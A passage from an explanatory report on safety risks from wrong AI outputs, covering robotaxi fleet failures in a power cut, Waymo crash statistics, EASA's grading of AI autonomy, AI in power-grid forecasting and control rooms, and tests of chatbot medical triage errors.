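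This was a correlated failure. One event presented the same difficulty to every car in the area, and because the cars ran the same software, they all requested help from remote workers. Remote workers are a good safeguard when one car has trouble, but a fleet shares them, so they offer the least protection when many cars need help at once. If the cars reach those workers over mobile networks, a power cut can remove the safeguard entirely.

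The stopped robotaxis also blocked one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Most of the people affected were not passengers. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that the city told residents to stay at home, and that police and fire crews directed traffic by hand at major junctions. The dark signals would have required this even without robotaxis, but a car stopped in a junction makes directing traffic harder, and a fire crew doing it is less available for fires. Cruise's cars had also repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, injuring the robotaxi's passenger.

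Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in batches. It then began updating the whole fleet with more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The update should help in the next power cut, but the next emergency may be different. Axios warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or fire. In a news story carried by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. His argument is persuasive, because a company can test how a whole fleet handles a simulated loss of signals and phone networks without waiting for a disaster.

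### How often robotaxis crash

Two bad events are too few to judge whether robotaxis are more dangerous than the drivers they replace. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo itself, which publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers on its safety data page. The comparison covers the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Per mile, it also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

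The reduction varies with the type of crash. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
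| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo reported that an earlier peer-reviewed paper by its researchers found similar results over 56.7 million miles, including 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The crash counts come from reports that US rules require companies to file, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. However, Waymo's staff chose the methods, and the choice of benchmark considerably affects the results.

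Waymo's benchmark for human drivers uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. This weighting is sensible because some districts are far more dangerous than others, but it makes the percentages depend heavily on the human figures. Waymo's own injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles.

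Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report even minor contact, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not be accurate for these cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

### Which humans to compare with

A more basic objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars with poor brakes. Beating that average is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo replies that comparing its service with the average shows the service's effect on today's roads, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober or professional drivers cover.

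Insurance data address part of the objection. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The comparison with careful drivers can only be estimated roughly. If they have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's cars have 64% fewer than they do, or about 48% fewer without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

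Other objections are smaller or harder to measure. A robotaxi travelling between customers has nobody inside to injure, but airbags go off in an empty car too, and crashes that set them off fell just as much. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is riskier. Waymo's total also covers many versions of its software, so it does not show how safe the latest one is. None of these objections seems large enough to cancel an 82% reduction. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers in the cities and conditions it covers.

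It does not extend to motorways or snow, or to other companies' cars. Cars with a low crash rate can also all share a fault, such as Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses. And crash rates mostly miss the kind of harm that the power cut could have caused, such as a patient dying because a stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Even its combined figure for serious injuries and deaths is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%.

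Deaths are much rarer. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the US average. By the 3/p rule used earlier, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short even if they had all been driven without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two to about 630 million.

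A company planning such a test also has to allow for bad luck, since even a very safe fleet will have some fatal crashes. To have an 80% chance of proving an improvement at the same level of confidence, the fleet would need to drive about 630 million miles if it has 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 2 billion if it has 50% fewer, and 14 billion if it has 20% fewer. At 5 million miles a week, 2 billion miles would take nearly eight years, and the software would change many times during that period.

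Simulation can fill some of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions test only crashes that human drivers have already had. They would not include a power cut that stops a whole fleet, and Cruise's engineers could hardly have simulated a sequence they considered absurd.

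Demanding proof about deaths before any deployment would be self-defeating, because that proof requires billions of miles of driving, which only deployment can produce. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument holds only if the cars are safer from the start. The injury data give good reason to believe that Waymo's cars are, but a new company has no such data, so it needs other evidence for its first cars.

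### How aviation grades authority

European aviation regulators want much of that evidence before a system enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority it has relative to the person using it. The scheme below comes from a concept paper EASA published in March 2024.

| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
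| 1B | Helps a person to choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions, which a person can override after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with nobody involved | None |

A system that suggests a radio frequency to a pilot is at level 1B. An automatic landing system is at level 2A if the pilot can monitor and override everything it does. A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human one is at 2B, and a fleet of drones is at 3A if one operator steps in only when an alarm sounds. An applicant who is in doubt has to assume the higher level. A system with several functions takes the level of its most autonomous function, and keeps it even when a person has taken over. On this scale, a robotaxi with remote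 staff would probably be at level 3A, or at 3B for decisions as fast as the Cruise car's.

The evidence that EASA expects depends on the system's AI level and on how dangerous a failure would be. Aviation engineers express the danger as an assurance level, from A for the most critical equipment down to D. EASA's paper lists objectives on matters such as training data, testing, explanations for users and the loss of human skills. Some apply at every AI level, and others only from 1B, 2A or 2B upwards. At higher assurance levels, fewer objectives are optional and more require independent checks.

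Keeping the two scales separate makes sense, because a system that only displays information can still be critical if the pilot has no other source of information. For now, EASA excludes machine learning from components at assurance levels A and B. It allows models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D, because it does not yet have adequate methods for showing that they work on new data.

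These are not yet binding rules. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn the approach into detailed specifications. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal for specific areas of aviation was due in 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that safety-related systems would not be allowed to keep learning while in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

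On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft third edition of the concept paper, the first to cover level 3, and took comments until 12 August. This is draft guidance, and EASA did not list the second formal proposal among the recent work it presented to Asian and Pacific regulators that September. The same presentation suggests a useful test for software tools, which is that a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on the outputs unchecked, the evidence should match the risk.

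The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against giving AI even limited authority where safety is critical. This limit would rule out level 2B and above. It would not by itself prevent accidents at level 1, where a pilot might accept bad advice as the doctors in Pakistan did. EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

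Aviation is moving more slowly partly because a car can usually stop within seconds, while an airliner has to keep flying with everyone on board. According to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, EASA does not expect to approve any system at level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at level 3B before 2050.

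## How could wrong outputs endanger energy supply?

A power grid, like an airliner, cannot stop while its operators work out what went wrong. If power stations produce less electricity than customers are using, their turbines slow down and the grid's frequency falls below the normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 hertz in Europe. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

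### From planning to control

AI outputs can upset the balance between energy supply and demand whether the AI is used close to the equipment or far from it. The table lists the uses furthest from the equipment first. The times are approximate and assume that somebody has noticed the error.

| Use of AI | A dangerous error | Time left to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A study overstates how much power a line can carry | Months or years |
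| Weather and demand forecasts | The forecast for a freezing evening is too low | Hours to days |
| Alarm sorting | An urgent alarm appears far down the list | Minutes |
| Advice to operators | The software recommends reconnecting a damaged line | Minutes |
| Automatic control | A battery charges when the grid is short of power | Seconds or less |

Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections to the grid. Planning is slow, so engineers have years to correct a mistake, but they may not notice it until the line first comes under strain.

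Errors can also go unnoticed in systems that run all day. ERCOT uses a program that repeatedly works out how much each power station should produce and at what price. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), faulty input data caused most of the odd prices its staff found, and some problems could escape detection for more than six months. ERCOT is developing an AI tool to find such problems sooner.

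### A forecast that is too low

In a hypothetical example, an AI model forecasts at noon on Monday that demand on a grid will peak at 40,000 megawatts (MW) on Tuesday evening. Operators arrange 43,000 MW of supply, which leaves a reserve of 3,000 MW for errors and breakdowns. But the model's training data included few evenings as cold as Tuesday's, and demand reaches 42,000 MW.

| Time | Demand (MW) | Supply available (MW) | Spare (MW) | What the safeguards do |
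|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | 40,000 (forecast) | 43,000 | 3,000 | Nothing, because the forecast looks normal |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | 39,000, or 1,500 above forecast | 43,000 | 4,000 | Operators see the gap and ask neighbouring grids for power |
| 6 p.m. | 42,000 | 43,000 | 1,000 | The reserve covers the forecast error |
| 6.10 p.m. | 42,000 | 41,600 | −400 | A 1,400 MW power station fails, and batteries and other stations raise their output within seconds |
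| 6.15 p.m. | 41,000 | 41,600 | 600 | Operators cut off 1,000 MW of demand |

Suppose a grid is short of power on a cold day because an AI forecast was wrong. The operators know about the error by 4 p.m., but the only idle power stations need twelve hours to start. Neighbouring grids have no power to spare because it is cold there too. If their operators use the same weather model, their forecasts may also be wrong.

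When the power station fails, the automatic reserve responds within seconds but is 400 MW too small. Motors across the grid slow slightly and use less power, so the frequency settles at a low level instead of collapsing. This gives the operators a few minutes. They cut 400 MW of demand to restore the balance and another 600 MW to prepare for the next breakdown. At 2 kW per home, half a million homes lose power. If the operators hesitated and the frequency kept falling, relays would automatically disconnect whole districts in a fraction of a second.

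These last safeguards prevent a total blackout by imposing a smaller one. The smaller blackout is better for the grid, but a patient whose ventilator is running on its battery is in danger in either case. The best chance to protect the patient was on Monday, when a second forecast could have prompted the operators to start the slow power stations. With 45,000 MW available, they could then have lost 1,400 MW without cutting anyone off.

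On an ordinary day, a forecast error usually costs only money, so the European Commission's draft seems reasonable in leaving demand forecasts outside the high-risk category. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on AI forecasts of weather and demand. Its finance chief said a one-degree error can change demand by about 100 MW, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. Covering a shortfall with emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

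### When cold causes both failures

In the invented grid, losing a 1,400 MW station causes a shortage only if the forecast is more than 1,600 MW too low. Suppose errors this large occur on 1% of days, and a station of this size fails at the evening peak on 2% of days. If the two are independent, they coincide on one day in 5,000, or about once every 14 years.

Large forecast errors and station losses are unlikely to be independent, because extreme cold makes demand hard to predict and also freezes equipment. If all the large forecast errors fall on very cold days, and the chance of losing a station on such days is 20%, the two coincide on one day in 500, or about once every 16 months.

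Texas experienced this combination in February 2021. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a presentation from a US government energy laboratory, reports that demand reached 69,000 MW, above the state's figure of 67,000 MW for an extreme winter peak. The excess was only about 3%, but the cold also disabled power stations and gas wells, which was a greater problem. Operators had to cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, many of the remaining power stations could have disconnected automatically. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to cold.

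None of this required AI, but the storm shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to a forecast's safety. Suppose a new model has smaller errors than the old one on most days, but on the four coldest days of the year its error is 8% instead of 5%. The extra error on those days adds only about 0.03 percentage points to its annual average. A utility that compared annual averages would choose the new model and get worse forecasts on the coldest days, when accuracy matters most.

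### What grid operators report using

In August 2025 ERCOT reported using two AI forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge remains in the grid's batteries, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. They average the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging helps when the models err in different directions, but it helps less on a day unlike any in the historical data they were all trained on.

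The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has run AI forecasts alongside its older models so that people can examine large disagreements, according to Verdict. It plans to stop using an old model once staff are confident in the new one. The old model may be worth keeping even if it is less accurate, because a sudden disagreement between the two is a simple warning that something unusual is happening.

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would take time to reach its potential at PJM, a large US grid operator. By 2026, US utilities were using AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody could audit, were holding back wider use (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that would go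 further by supporting grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

### Language models in the control room

The case for giving control room operators more help is strong. Kroposki notes that a control room can receive 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and mental strain among operators' problems. A sorting tool that picked out 20 alarms an hour would give operators three minutes to investigate each one, but it could also leave out an important one, and they would have no reason to look for it.

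Kroposki's laboratory has built prototypes that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One, eGridGPT, combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that can test a recommendation before an operator acts on it. The laboratory aims to run 1,000 scenarios in half an hour.

Another prototype sorts alarms. In Kroposki's example, measurements stop arriving from many substations, and the software offers to restart the data link. It then detects overloaded lines and falling frequency, and offers to recalculate the power flows and adjust the power stations' output. The operator answers yes or no to each offer. Finally, the software warns that demand will probably rise within two hours and that the grid may be heading for the first level of emergency alert, and it identifies the procedure that applies.

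A simulation can expose advice that breaks the laws of physics, such as sending more power through a line than it can carry. It offers less protection if it uses the same wrong measurements as the language model, much as the waterworks limiter fails when it shares an analyser with the model. In Kroposki's example, some measurements are missing just when the operator needs advice. The yes-or-no questions keep a person in charge, but someone under pressure may simply keep pressing yes, the same automation bias that affected the doctors in Pakistan.

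Kroposki describes what the prototypes do but doesn't report how often they are wrong, and ends by asking how to validate an AI system's performance. One way would be to plant errors in replays of past emergencies, much as airports test screeners with fictitious weapons, and compare how operators perform with and without the software. Tests on quiet days would reveal little, since Kroposki says operators most need help in emergencies, when they also have the least time to check advice. The FDA treats that lack of time as a reason for stricter oversight of medical software.

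In its 2025 review, ERCOT lists language models only as a possible future use. It suggests that they could recommend emergency actions, including cutting off customers' power, but warns that they lack safety guardrails, are not adapted to physical principles, and have limited reliability in critical applications.

Security rules are another obstacle. Kroposki says the cybersecurity standards of NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, currently allow no cloud services for these operations. His laboratory therefore wants models that can run on a utility's own computers, or even on a laptop. Running them locally keeps the control room from depending on an outside company's connection and updates, but it may rule out the most capable models.

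### The joint guidance of December 2025

Power grids, pipelines and waterworks all depend on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia and Britain, published joint advice on using AI in it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US cybersecurity agency that led the work with its Australian counterpart, sets out four principles:

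1. Understand AI, including how it can fail, and train staff to check its outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor.
2. Consider whether the task needs AI, since an established method may be good enough and simpler.
3. Establish clear responsibilities and test the system away from live equipment first.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safes, including a way to bypass or replace the AI.

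Language models can invent plausible but false information, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They find that predictive models typically run closer to the equipment, while language models are typically used on business networks.

That advice does not clearly cover a language model that recommends which districts to cut off. An operator would make the decision, but with three minutes and a screen full of alarms, the operator may have nothing else to base it on. Under the "principal basis" test that applies to US federal agencies, the recommendation would probably count as high-impact. A stricter reading of the joint guidance seems to fit its purpose better. It would keep language models out of such decisions unless operators can check the recommendations in time.

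CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Some equipment, such as a protective relay, acts too fast for a person to approve each action, so people exercise their responsibility beforehand by setting and testing the limits.

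The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds set in advance for when to switch. This works better for a demand forecast, which operators can compare with actual demand within hours, than for an alarm sorter, because nobody counts the alarms it wrongly ranked as unimportant. The agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills that manual control requires.

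The agencies also tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a system checks 10,000 readings a day, one of which shows a real fault, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 100 false alarms for each real fault, even though it is right about 99% of the time. Staff who have to investigate that many every day will probably start to ignore the alarms.

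One example in the guidance describes an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, but the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, a missed fault, which can let a generator break down on a cold evening when the grid has no reserve left. Utilities are also not required to follow the guidance.

### Reactors and pipelines

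Nuclear regulators start from strict rules written long before modern AI. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they said was neither a set of requirements nor guidance. It bases the management of an AI system on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. EASA uses much the same two scales for aircraft. The regulators also want developers to apply existing safety engineering, document their systems and manage them from design to retirement, according to a 2024 briefing from WINS, an institute for nuclear security. They add that people and AI need "the right balance of trust" (quoted by NucNet).

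Use has grown quickly since then. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched an assistant for US nuclear plants, developed with industry groups, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). By October, nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations, and most had accepted, according to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

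An assistant of this kind doesn't control the reactor directly, but a technician could follow its wrong answer about a valve. The reactor's protection system is designed to shut it down automatically if conditions become dangerous, whatever the assistant wrote. However, a sudden shutdown can remove more than 1,000 MW from the grid. If grid operators are already relying on a bad forecast, that loss could cause a power cut.

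Gas pipelines leave more time to correct some errors, because the gas already in the pipes can cover a shortfall for a while. Excess pressure is more urgent. In September 2018 workers in Massachusetts disconnected an old gas main that still held the pressure sensors for the local network. As the sensor reading fell, the valves that control pressure let in more gas. The backup valves relied on the same main, so they failed too. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. An AI controller using the same sensor would have received the same false reading, and only a relief valve or a separate sensor could have corrected the error.

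Gas and electricity can also fail together. During the Texas storm, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. A model that selects which districts to cut off therefore needs data on where the gas compressors are.

### Would anyone know?

A wrong output on a power grid may go unnoticed, even when it contributes to a failure. If the power station in the invented example had kept running, the grid would have got through the evening with 1,000 MW to spare, and nobody outside the control room would have heard about the wrong forecast. When the station did fail, an inquiry could easily have blamed the station alone.

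Tracing a software error is hard even without AI. In August 2003 a fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and its operators realised how serious their problems were too late to prevent a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Engineers then needed weeks to find the fault in the code. A machine-learning model may have no faulty line of code to find, so investigators depend on records of its inputs and outputs. Those records are often missing. One expert told Wilden that "most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read", or what it did and why.

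Regulators do not always know where utilities use AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to list every use of AI in their operations, noting that the true extent "remains unclear", Utility Dive reports. Utilities there will also have to report on their AI twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). Known uses include inspections, customer service and models of power cuts (King, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The inventory will show regulators where to look for errors, but it will not identify the errors themselves.

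Under these conditions, a clean record would prove little. Suppose investigators identified AI as a cause in only one in ten of the power cuts it contributed to. By the 3/p rule, ten years without a recorded case would be consistent with up to three such power cuts a year. If investigators identified every case, the same record would limit the rate to about one every three years. Logs that made this possible would therefore make the evidence ten times stronger, though they would not make the grid safer. CISA and its partners recommend keeping logs and labelling the AI's actions so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of people and other machines.

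## How do wrong outputs cause danger in health care?

A chatbot may wrongly advise someone with a dangerous illness to wait before seeking care. That person is usually at home, and nobody else may ever see the advice, so most of the evidence on these errors comes from tests on written cases. The results depend heavily on how researchers run the tests.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the patient needs, which at worst means a missed emergency. Over-triage is the opposite error, a false alarm.

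A missed emergency delays care, and the patient may not suspect an error until the illness gets worse.

A false alarm usually means a lost evening and perhaps some needless tests for the patient, but it can also harm other people. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how language models triage patients, cites research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes. Suppose a department can treat 100 patients in an evening and normally receives 90. If chatbots send it another 20 who could have stayed at home, ten people will still be waiting at the end of the evening. One of them may be someone who has never used a chatbot and has a serious illness with vague symptoms.

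A chatbot's rate of missed emergencies means little without its rate of false alarms, and vice versa, because it could avoid missing any emergency by sending everyone to hospital, or avoid all false alarms by sending nobody.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The first independent safety test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* the next month. It used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

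They ran each of the resulting 60 cases under 16 conditions, which combined the patient's race (Black or white) and sex, whether family or friends played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines.

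Half the cases had a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In 65% of the responses for patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended more urgent care than they needed, mostly by one level. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department, so the unnecessary visits would take up doctors' appointments instead.

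The 52% comes from only two illnesses. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when a person with diabetes lacks insulin, accounted for the other five. In one asthma response, the chatbot identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), it made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Adding those responses to the original 64 would lower the miss rate to 17%.

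Comments from family or friends mattered only in the other half of the cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels reasonable. In these cases, the chatbot's advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone played the symptoms down and in 3.3% when nobody did. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, but 30 of the 32 shifts that followed such comments stayed within the range doctors accepted. Of all 40 shifts, only 21 were towards less urgent care. The test did not cover patients whose relatives leave out symptoms altogether, for whom the danger is greater.

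Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an important one. A separate safeguard, a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, worked erratically. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also reported normal blood tests, which did not make the patient any safer.

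### Did the answer format cause the errors?

The test's prompt told the chatbot to choose one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this format affected the result. Their two studies support different conclusions.

The first used 17 new scenarios and five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Accuracy rose from 63.6% in the exam-like format to 70.1% when the messages resembled a patient's and the models could answer freely. The effect was much larger in an asthma case where the researchers changed only the answer format. Three of the models recommended emergency care in 0%, 16% and 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but in every trial when they could answer in free text. The other two, both Claude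 models, were right every time in both formats.

The second study, a closer replication, tested six models on the 60 original cases and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording and answer format | Accuracy on all cases | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
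| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Here, with the patient's wording, free text was slightly less accurate than the original prompt and more than doubled the apparent miss rate for emergencies. The researchers first published study one alone, under a title that described the cause as "not model capability", but the current title uses "not only".

The 50% also needs interpretation, because all the free-text answers that counted as misses recommended care within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. Many told the patient to be seen that day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the two language models that scored the answers rated this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample considered most of it safe. But such advice protects patients only if they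 read to the end, have a glucose meter and use it.

The format cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. In the asthma case with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13 of 16 responses, including the one to the standard version of the prompt. The six models in the replication received that same prompt, including the demand for a letter, and chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. Together, the papers suggest that the product had a real weakness in at least one kind of emergency, but that 52% is a poor estimate of how often it would miss emergencies in general.

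### OpenAI's response and later models

An OpenAI spokesperson said the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The spokesperson said the product was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that OpenAI was still improving it for a limited group of users.

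OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that physicians compared 3,500 responses and found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, missed fewer warning signs and referrals than older models did. It also missed fewer than other physicians who had written answers with unlimited time and internet access. In July, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's health features to all US adults. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated health space, so a test of that space alone would not have covered most of them.

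Later models still miss emergencies in independent tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, the share that recommended less urgent care than needed (under-triage) was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

*CARE-Bench* bears more directly on OpenAI's defence, because it reveals a patient's story in stages and checks whether the model asks for missing facts. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models at 269 points in such stories. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 19% of the time, or 34% when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. A chatbot designed for follow-up questions is safer only if it asks them before giving advice that ends the conversation.

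This benchmark counts same-day care as urgent, so it avoids the gap in the four-level scale. The table shows some of the results obtained without the extra instruction.

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% |

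The two errors trade off almost perfectly here. HuatuoGPT-o1 missed most of the urgent cases even though it was built for medicine. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 51 urgent cases, and a length limit may have cut off about 14% of the answers, some before the main advice.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric triage is harder in one respect, because no blood test shows how urgent a crisis is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 invented cases, a quarter of them emergencies. They ran most of their tests in March and April 2026 and gave each chatbot all the relevant facts of a case in one long message.

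The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified severe deterioration but rated the case as less urgent because a familiar sign, such as a clear intention to die, was absent. In their other 763 errors, they overestimated the urgency. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms.

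The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed. These ratings are dangerous because they give no warning of the error. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse for review would have caught none of the 23. The high ratings don't show that the chatbots were especially sure of their mistakes, because 95.6% of all their ratings were high. Even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, 23 errors would all have high ratings about a third of the time (0.956²³ ≈ 0.36).

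Letting the chatbots answer in a free-text sentence instead of choosing a level made little difference, unlike in the asthma cases. They still recognised 96% of emergencies. Newer models were not always better at recognising emergencies. A newer Gemini Pro was 25 points more accurate overall than an older one, but the share of emergencies it recognised was 3.6 points lower.

The clinicians who rated the cases agreed with one another in only 63% of comparisons, so some of the false alarms may be matters of opinion. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft and own its stock. The company makes a competing health assistant, which was not among the 15 chatbots.

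### From an error rate to a number of people

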